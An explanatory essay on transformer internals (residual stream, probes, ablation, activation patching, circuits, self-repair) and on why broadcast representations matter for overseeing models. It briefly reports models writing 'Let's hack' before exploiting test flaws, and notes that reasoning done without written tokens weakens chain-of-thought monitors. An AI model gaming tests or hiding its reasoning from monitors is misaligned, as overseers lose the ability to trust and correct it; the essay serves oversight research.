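# How broadly information is broadcast inside transformers and why monitoring depends on it

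## How a transformer stores and moves information

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Nearly all of the leading ones are transformers, a design from 2017 in which a stack of similar layers predicts what comes next in a passage. Along the way, the network computes a lot of information that appears in neither the passage nor the prediction, such as that a name belongs to a basketball player or that a piece of code contains a bug. The network represents this information as long lists of numbers, which some parts produce and other parts use.

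A piece of information in a transformer may serve one narrow purpose and be used by only a few parts of the network. It may also be *broadcast*, meaning that it is in a common form that many parts use for many purposes. The difference matters to anyone who wants to oversee a model by examining its internal computation as well as its output. An overseer who can read the common form can follow whatever appears in it, but information that passes between two components in a format only they use could be almost anywhere.

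### The residual stream

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching these ideas to non-experts, reports that "Colosseum" is split into four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. At each token's position in the text, the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. At first this vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. The model's layers, of which GPT-3 has 96, then revise it one after another. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

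The layers revise it by adding to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe the residual stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer makes two additions, one from an attention block and one from an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). If *x* is the vector at some position when it enters a layer, then, in the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

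*m* = *x* + Attention(*x* and the vectors at earlier positions)

new *x* = *m* + MLP(*m*)

The attention block contains many parallel heads. Each head assigns a weight to every position up to and including the current one, applies a fixed linear map to the vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the vector at the current position. One set of matrices determines which positions a head reads from and another determines what it copies, so the two can vary independently. The MLP block works on a single position at a time. Each of its neurons computes one number from the vector at that position, then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the same position.

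Heads and neurons therefore both *read* from the residual stream, meaning they take a linear projection of it as input, and *write* to it, meaning they add to it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each score is also a sum, so one can calculate how much each head or MLP block contributed directly to a given prediction.

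Whatever a component writes stays in the sum unless another component cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons do this. If none does, layer 90 can still read what layer 10 wrote.

This picture omits a rescaling step before each block, which matters little here. It also fits some recent models less exactly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes models with several coupled residual streams instead of one. According to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), an analysis of the 284-billion-parameter version, a read map combines the streams into a single input for each block, a write map distributes the block's output among them, and a third map mixes the streams as they pass from layer to layer. Later layers can still read what earlier layers wrote, but it may be blended across streams.

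### Two routes for information

During one forward pass (one run through all the layers), information can move up through the layers at its own position by remaining in the sum. It can also move forward in the text when an attention head at a later position reads it. It cannot move backward, because a mask stops each position from reading later ones.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example that uses both routes. The prompt is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the position of "Jordan", the model combines the current token with the information that the previous one was "Michael". MLP blocks use this combination much as a database uses a key, and write what the model has stored about the man, including "basketball" and "Chicago". The text up to that point doesn't mention a sport. Several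 tokens later, at "of", the model retrieves "basketball" from the "Jordan" position and predicts it.

Information moves to later positions and higher layers until it reaches the top layer. The attention heads in layer 21 read the vectors that layer 20 outputs, so if "basketball" first appears at the "Jordan" position in layer 20, later positions can obtain it only from layer 21 upward. Each further hop between positions takes at least one more layer.

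Information in the top layer can return to the first layer only through a written token. The model selects a token, the surrounding software appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. The mask prevents the new token from affecting the vectors at earlier positions, so those stay the same and the next run gains only the token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading what models write on this constraint. A choice among 100,000 tokens conveys less than 17 bits, while the vector used to choose the token holds thousands of numbers.

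Some experimental architectures remove the restriction by letting a model reason in continuous vectors. Korbak and colleagues single these out as a threat to oversight, because such a model might not need to put any of its reasoning into words.

### Directions

A residual stream vector has to hold many pieces of information at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard account, in which each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors. Writing a concept means adding its direction, multiplied by the concept's strength, and several concepts are stored as the sum of these scaled directions. In the best-known illustration, which uses word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

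A space with 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Two directions picked at random in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.01, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. A model can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Each active concept then looks like a faint trace of many others, but this interference stays low as long as few concepts are active at a time.

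Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network that compressed five features into two dimensions and then recovered them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, it stored extra ones, with some interference between them. Full-size models are under strong pressure to do something similar. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain a hundred neurons for every dimension available to carry their output to the layers above.

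Researchers now dispute how far superposition explains the behaviour of individual neurons. Many neurons appear to respond to unrelated things, and for years superposition was the leading explanation. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong, at least for the image model that supplied much of the original evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) replied to Cammarata in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* with measurements on 23 open models, finding that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly intact. This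 dispute is about neurons, which sit inside the MLP blocks, and it leaves open how tightly concepts are packed in the residual stream. The usual methods for reading and editing the stream need only the weaker assumption that concepts have directions.

### Four tools

A probe is a small classifier that detects one chosen property from an activation, the vector at a given layer and position. To build one, researchers collect texts with and without the property, record the model's activations on them, and fit a direction along which the two groups separate. The score for a new activation is its projection onto that direction. Probes take little compute to run, but researchers have to choose the property in advance and find labelled examples of it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can use, but doesn't show whether any component of the model uses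 it.

Ablation tests whether a model uses something by removing it and checking how the model's behavior changes. A researcher can replace a head's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since there is nothing special about zero. A researcher can also ablate a single direction by subtracting the activation's projection onto it. The results can mislead because models contain backup heads that do little until another head is ablated, then produce much the same output as that head. In one study, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated component looked less than a third as important as it was.

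Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run, and Heimersheim and Nanda treat both zero and mean ablation as special cases of it. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart. If the prediction moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence in place of the Louvre prompt would instead locate information about the prompt's language. Copying an activation from a run that shows some behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary.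 A component can be sufficient without being necessary if another component could also produce the behaviour alone.

A swap is a more precise patch that exchanges one concept for another and leaves the rest of the activation alone. To do this, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how much of each of two directions an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and keep everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. An activation with 5 units of "Texas" and 0.2 of "California" ends up with 0.2 of "Texas" and 5 of "California". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did much the same with groups of learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they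 suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as a step towards finding the capital, although neither the question nor the answer names the state.

The logit lens needs no labelled examples. It applies the unembedding, which normally operates only after the last layer, to an activation from an intermediate layer to produce a ranked list of tokens. This works at any layer and position. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 activation at "Tower". Patching that activation into a prompt about the Colosseum changed the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". However, a concept the model relies on may not rank near the top, and later layers may overwrite a concept that does. In early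 layers the list is often gibberish, because the method assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues designed their Jacobian lens to correct for differences in meaning between layers.

### Chain of thought and the readers inside

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Developers train *reasoning models* to write such text at length. In the simplest form of this training, they reward the final answer and put no direct pressure on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues see this as an opportunity because a model's reasoning may openly state an intention that its answer would conceal. In recorded cases, models wrote things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads the reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags what looks suspicious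 so that the developer can block the response or examine it further.

Such a monitor can check only what the model writes down. Long enough chains of computation have to pass through written tokens, for the reason given above, but a model can do a fair amount of computation within a single forward pass, and the amount appears to be growing. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly.

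How the model's own components use the residual stream affects what an inspector would find there. Information in the stream may not be read by any later component. A single attention head typically projects the much larger stream vector down to 64 or 128 dimensions, and a direction that falls outside this projection has no effect on the head. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that one can estimate the connections between layers from the weights alone, by multiplying the matrix an earlier layer uses to write by the matrix a later layer uses to read. A product near zero means that the later layer does not read what the earlier one wrote, even if it is still in the stream.

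Nanda argues that training should favour a consistent direction for any concept that many circuits produce and many others use, much as programmers agree on a standard interface. When one circuit writes a concept for only one other circuit to read, a standard direction is unnecessary, and the two may use one that nothing else reads. Both arrangements can exist in the same residual stream. Every component in later layers could read either kind of direction, which leaves open the question of which ones do.

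## Present, used, broadcast, verbalizable: five claims that are easily confused

People often say that a model "knows" something without specifying whether any of its components reads the information. Suppose a model processes a Spanish passage that never names its language. Saying that the model knows the language could mean any of five things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Meaning in this case | Test that establishes it |
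|---|---|---|
| Present | A classifier can recover the language from the activations | A probe that beats a control on fresh examples |
| Used | Changing the representation of the language, and nothing else, changes some behaviour | Ablation, patching or a swap |
| Broadcast | Many components read one representation of the language, for many different computations | The same swap across many tasks, together with a count of the components that read the direction |
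| Verbalizable | The model could name the language if asked | Asking it |
| Verbalized | The model has named the language in its answer or chain of thought | Reading the text |

Information that is broadcast is also used, since many computations draw on it. Information that is used must be present in some form, though a simple classifier may not be able to recover it. Most other inferences among the five claims have counterexamples.

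In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested the Spanish case on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by swapping the directions that their Jacobian lens assigns to "Spanish" and "French". When asked to name the language, the model then answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout in all four tasks, but the swap changed the model's behaviour in only two. So a model can use a representation for one behaviour and not for another, even when the representation is present in both cases. The model's answer, "French", was also a poor guide to the information that kept its continuation in Spanish.

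### Present but unused

A high probe score does not show that a model relies on the property being probed, though many researchers once took it as evidence of this. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested small networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did about equally well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%.

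They also built an artificial task out of strings of letters, in which the letter *c* appeared at random and had no bearing on the answer. The networks encoded its presence anyway, and larger networks did so more than smaller ones. These experiments show that networks store information the task doesn't require, but they don't show that the information goes unused, because nobody removed it to see what would happen.

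*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing that property from its representations. The model was BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. The method fits a linear probe for the property, deletes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats this with new probes until none does appreciably better than guessing. If this worsens the model's word predictions more than deleting the same number of random directions does, the model was using the property.

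A probe identified whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting that information left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. A probe for broad parts of speech, such as noun or verb, scored 92%, and deleting that information cut word prediction accuracy to 62%, while deleting random directions left it at 90%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much deletion reduced word prediction accuracy.

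The result for phrases is narrow. Elazar and colleagues edited the representation just before the word-prediction step, and they suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. In that test, BERT's input also included the word it was predicting. When they hid the word, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than the random control did. Their largest effect came from erasing grammatical dependencies, but it is hard to interpret because this removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much damage.

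Later work has found the same mismatch inside a single probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and told the model to answer deceptively. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

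Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score much more, so someone watching the probe would have seen a large change while the model behaved almost as before. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. This is decent evidence that the probe mixes features the model uses with features it doesn't, but the exact ratio is not very reliable.

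### Used, though a probe scores poorly

A model can use information that linear probes recover only weakly. Elazar and colleagues were therefore too quick, at least for linear probes, to reason that a model cannot be using information if a probe does no better than chance. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image transformer trained to count shapes. They took a shape that appeared in both a two-shape image and a one-shape image, and copied its middle-layer vector from the first image into the second. This changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although the shape was the same. Linear probes recovered the count only weakly from these vectors.

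In the last layers the pattern reversed. Probes now read the count from the shapes' vectors with over 90% accuracy, but copying those vectors had no effect. Huang and Chang suggest that the model had by then moved the count to the separate position where it makes its prediction, though they call this explanation preliminary. With three or four shapes, the copied middle-layer vectors often failed to restore the full count, so they may carry a partial signal rather than the count itself.

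A probe can also be uninformative because it succeeds at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the full activation of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, performed at ceiling at every layer. Intervening along a single axis had its largest effect at layer 5, but the probe's results did not distinguish that layer from the others.

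Interventions also differ in what they establish. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) points out that ablation can show that a channel helps a network without showing how the network uses it. The network may depend on the channel for something other than the content its designers intended it to carry. A swap is a more demanding test because researchers must predict a specific new answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, it answered "6". If they had ablated "spider" instead, a wrong answer would have shown only that something in that direction mattered.

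### Verbalizable and verbalized

The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8", so the model used a concept it did not verbalize.

A concept can also be verbalizable for some time before anything prompts the model to express it. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" to Sonnet 4.5's activations while it read the user's message, then asked whether it had detected an implanted thought. The model did not say "lightning" until it reached the point in its reply where it was supposed to name the thought.

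A concept's appearance in the lens readout does not establish that it is verbalizable, because the lens only estimates this from average effects over many texts. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects the lens both to miss concepts and to produce false positives. Having a lens direction for a concept also does not guarantee that pushing on it will make the model report the concept. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes injecting "lightning" into Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. The word rose far up the model's ranking of possible answers but remained about a hundred times too low for the model to report it.

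The opposite error occurs with facts about who did what to whom. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) gave three open models sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. At the end of the sentence, a probe on the full residual stream identified who had acted on whom about 98% of the time. On the J-space part of the same activation, which a few lens directions can reconstruct, the probe scored 57% to 59%, slightly worse than on a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. When asked directly who had done the treating or the teaching, the models chose correctly 79% to 99% of the time. The information was therefore verbalizable when tested by direct questions, but the lens-based reading mostly missed it.

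The 98% needs a qualification, because a probe trained on two pairs of nouns did worse than chance on a third at the end of the sentence. It had not found a general direction for "the one who acts". Again, a poor probe score did not rule out use. In the largest Gemma model, ablating the J-space part at the person's token cut accuracy on these questions from 99% to 74%, although the other two models showed no damage specific to roles. Dawlah and colleagues also found directions that shifted two of the models' answers about roles but affected the underlying assignment no more than control edits did. This result is weak because their check that the edits were strong enough failed on all three models.

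A model can represent the same information in two ways, only one of which is verbalizable. Gurnee and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines of text at about the right width with no numbers in the lens readout, and that swapping number directions did not move the line breaks. When they asked the model for the line's length, numbers appeared in the readout, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed that answer. The model uses some representation to place the line breaks, but apparently not the one it uses to answer other questions about length.

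### Broadcast and redundancy

Information can be widely available in a model because many components read a single shared copy, or because there are many copies, each read by one component. Only the first case is broadcast, but probes can score just as high in just as many places in the second.

Editing activations affects a broadcast representation and redundant copies differently. Changing a broadcast representation changes the input to every component that reads it, whereas changing one redundant copy affects only one component, and sometimes has no visible effect because a backup takes over. An overseer can read the information from any copy but has to find every copy to remove it.

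Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found signs of both arrangements in GPT-2 small by applying the weight comparison that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021 to the whole model. For a write matrix *W* and a later component's read matrix *R*, the coupling is

*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *C* runs from 0 to 1. In a stream with *d* dimensions, *C*² averages 1/*d* for components with random orientations, so any pair of components can be compared with chance. Wang's map of the strongest couplings shows that the first two layers consist mostly of heads whose output many later heads can read. This is a broadcast pattern in the weights, though weights show only which channels are available. Whether information passes along them on a given text is a separate matter.

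The model has redundant attention heads for copying a sequence from earlier in the same text. Five heads were already known to do this. When Wang froze their outputs at their average values, the model lost 60.8% of the benefit it normally gets from having seen the sequence before. Based on the couplings, these five belong to a community of 30 heads. Freezing all 30 removed 94.7% of the benefit, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of 30. The other 25 heads each do little individually, but together they duplicate much of what the five do.

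Broadcast information need not correspond to a word either. Wang pooled the couplings of all the attention heads to find the directions most of them share, then picked the two most closely tied to position in the text rather than to token identity. Deleting those two directions removed 82% to 96% of the copying benefit in six models. A model would probably struggle to put such a direction into words, although Wang did not test this.

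### Two directions, one with many readers

An invented example separates presence, variance and readership. Let the activation at some layer be

*x* = *s***a** + 3*t***b**

where **a** and **b** are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The values *s* and *t* are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Perhaps *s* records whether the text is a question and *t* whether the current line is indented. Of 50 components in later layers, 40 read **a** and 2 read **b**.

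The variance is 1² = 1 along **a** and 3² = 9 along **b**, so **a** accounts for 10% of the total and **b** for 90%. Any method that ranks directions by variance puts **b** first.

Without noise, a probe for *s* that projects *x* onto **a** and checks the sign is right every time, and the same procedure with **b** recovers *t* every time. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 in each direction, each probe errs less than once in a million attempts. If the standard deviation rises to 1, the probe for *t* is still right 99.9% of the time and the probe for *s* only 84%, even though **b** has fewer readers than **a**.

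Counting readers gives a different picture. A component with read vector **r** receives

**r**·*x* = *s*(**r**·**a**) + 3*t*(**r**·**b**)

and one can calculate **r**·**a** and **r**·**b** from the weights of each component. The first product is nonzero for 40 components and the second for 2. Intervening confirms it. Flipping *s* moves the activation by 2 units and changes the input to 40 components, while flipping *t* moves it by 6 units and changes the input to 2.

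This still doesn't show which direction matters more for a particular behaviour. The two readers of **b** might determine the next token while most readers of **a** barely affect it. To establish that **a** is broadcast, one would flip *s* in many tasks and check that the answers change appropriately, much as Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents.

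In a redundant version of the example, 40 separate directions each carry *s*, and a different component reads each one. Because their coefficients always agree, the directions add up to a single combined direction, so observing activations can't distinguish 40 copies from one. Editing only one of the 40 directions can distinguish them, because only one component's input would change.

Real networks show similar gaps between variance and function. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its input by two features, one simple and one complex. It classified by both perfectly, using the same kind of final step for each. Yet in the layer before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for about 5%, partly because features that a network learns first tend to take up more of the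 variance.

High-variance directions can still matter a lot. In GPT-2-medium, deleting the two with the highest variance removed 88.5% of the copying benefit, compared with 82.5% for the two that Wang chose, but it also raised the model's error on ordinary text by more than twice as much.

In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and to name it. When they swapped the J-space parts of two concepts, the swapped-in concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. An equally large swap of the remainder had this effect in 5% of trials.

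## Evidence that information is used by a few components

Most of the evidence for local use comes from circuit studies. Researchers pick one narrow behaviour and search for a small set of attention heads or other components that can still produce it when the rest are ablated. The best-known example is a study of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

### Indirect object identification

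The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated similar sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the gap between the model's scores for the two names. The gap averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

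A model can get the answer by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that implement this rule using a method they call path patching. It replaces what one head sends to one chosen receiver with what the head would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names, and it stops the change from travelling through any other head. If this shrinks the gap, the connection matters. They started with the heads that affect the final scores directly, then worked backwards to the heads that affect those, and ended with 26 heads in seven classes.

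| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record where it is |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and record the same location |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The final "to" | Fetch that record and turn the name movers away from "John" |
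| Name mover | 3 | The final "to" | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The final "to" | Attend to a name and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The final "to" | Take over if the name movers fail |

The name movers will copy almost any name they attend to, so the S-inhibition heads largely settle the answer by changing where they attend. ("S" stands for the subject, here John.) Wang and colleagues found that these heads send two signals, the repeated name itself and the location of its first occurrence. To separate them, they took the heads' outputs from altered sentences and patched them into the original. Swapping the first two names, for example, reverses the location signal but leaves "John" as the repeated name. The results fit a simple sum:

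gap ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

Here *p* is 1 if the location signal is intact and −1 if it points to the other name. Similarly, *t* is 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it carries an unrelated name and −1 if it carries the other name. Reversing only the location brought the measured gap to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Reversing only the name left the gap at 1.77. These results suggest that a few heads write mostly a pointer, which a few later heads use to decide where to attend. This pointer is a good candidate for information in a private format.

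With every other attention head ablated, the 26 heads kept 87% of the gap, but this result depended heavily on the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences built on the same template, which removes the particular names but preserves the grammar. They also left the MLP blocks intact, and the model could not do the task at all when they ablated every MLP block after the first. The 26 heads make up nearly a fifth of the model's 144, a large share for one very simple rule, although each acts at only one or two places in the sentence.

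More than one circuit can achieve a high recovery figure. A simpler version with 13 heads, which left out the negative and backup name movers among others, came within 0.1 of the full model's gap, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the damage to both should be similar. It was similar when the heads were chosen at random or by class. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the circuit's gap and the model's gap 3.09 apart, so the model has other ways of doing the task that the circuit omits.

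The account did correctly predict that repeating both names would confuse a model that relies on detecting repetition. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" instead did not have this effect. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Correctly predicting a new failure makes the account harder to dismiss on those grounds.

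### Tracing facts and editing them

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a similar approach to investigate where a model stores a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model predicts "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, adds noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" until the model no longer predicts "Seattle". It then restores the original activation at one layer and position at a time and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. Among MLP blocks, restoring those in the middle layers at the subject's last token had the largest effect, which fits the idea that the model retrieves facts at the position of the name. Meng and colleagues then rewrote the weights of one such block, and the model produced a new fact in place of the old one.

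In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing gave no insight into which MLP layer would be best to edit when replacing one fact with another. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little, even though many researchers had treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found where a fact is stored. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but which layer was edited predicted success far better.

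Later components read the sum of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream, so a layer that never contributed the old fact can still write the new one strongly enough to override it. A successful edit therefore shows only that the layer can influence the answer, which is true of many layers. It doesn't show that the old information is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

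In causal tracing, restoring a few activations can recover the model's answer, so those activations carry enough information to produce it. But it was a mistake to infer that the fact is stored only in their layer.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the gap fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which normally contribute little, had begun to supply the answer. Wang and colleagues suspected that these backups arose from training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks with backup components.

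McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the change affect later layers. On most prompts the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the direct contribution and may break later components too.

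A later attention layer made up for part of the loss by contributing more than usual. When attention layer 18 was ablated on one prompt, for example, layer 20 compensated in this way. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less when it was already reduced. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. Ranking components by the damage their removal does will therefore underrate layers whose removal is compensated for, and may leave them out of the circuit.

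McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text from the models' training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it varied too much from one token to the next for any fixed correction to work, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

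Some of the repair involves no backup at all. A model rescales the residual stream before converting it to scores, dividing by a factor *S* that grows with the length of the vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor *S*′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change for a head with no other components after it:

change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

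If a token has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, then ablating the head changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. The 2% difference in scaling hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Because of it, a small ablation effect is not necessarily a sign of redundancy.

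Because of self-repair, circuits found by ablation tend to be too small, which weakens them as evidence of local use. Yet McGrath and colleagues also observed that ablating one attention layer left the direct contributions of most later attention layers almost unchanged, as expected if few of them depended on its output. They measured only contributions to a single token's score, however, so a later layer could use the missing output for some other purpose and still look unaffected.

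### Information that lasts for one layer

Self-repair appears only when someone intervenes, but *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in ordinary forward passes. The paper compared the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream with the vector that the next layer adds. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two tend to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and some pairs of layers as low as −0.4. Layers further apart do not show this opposition.

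Cancellation between adjacent layers is perhaps the most general evidence for local use, because it doesn't depend on a particular task. If layer 11 cancels something that layer 10 wrote, only layer 11 had the chance to use it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers write candidate features and the following layer removes the unsuitable ones. The pattern appears only later in training. When they varied the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

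The cancellation is only partial. For two contributions of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first, and the rest stays available to later layers. The average also combines directions that are cancelled almost entirely with others that are strengthened. A single layer can contain dozens of heads and thousands of neurons, so many components may still use information that lasts for only one layer. GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern, so a circuit traced there may not be typical of newer models.

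### Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Tracing heads by hand took a great deal of work for one rule in a small model. By 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had a more automated method for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they used in the experiment described earlier that swapped Texas for California. They trained a replacement model in which 30 million learned features replace the neurons in the MLP blocks. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which features were active and how strongly each affected the others and the output. The researchers remove the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output and group related features by hand.

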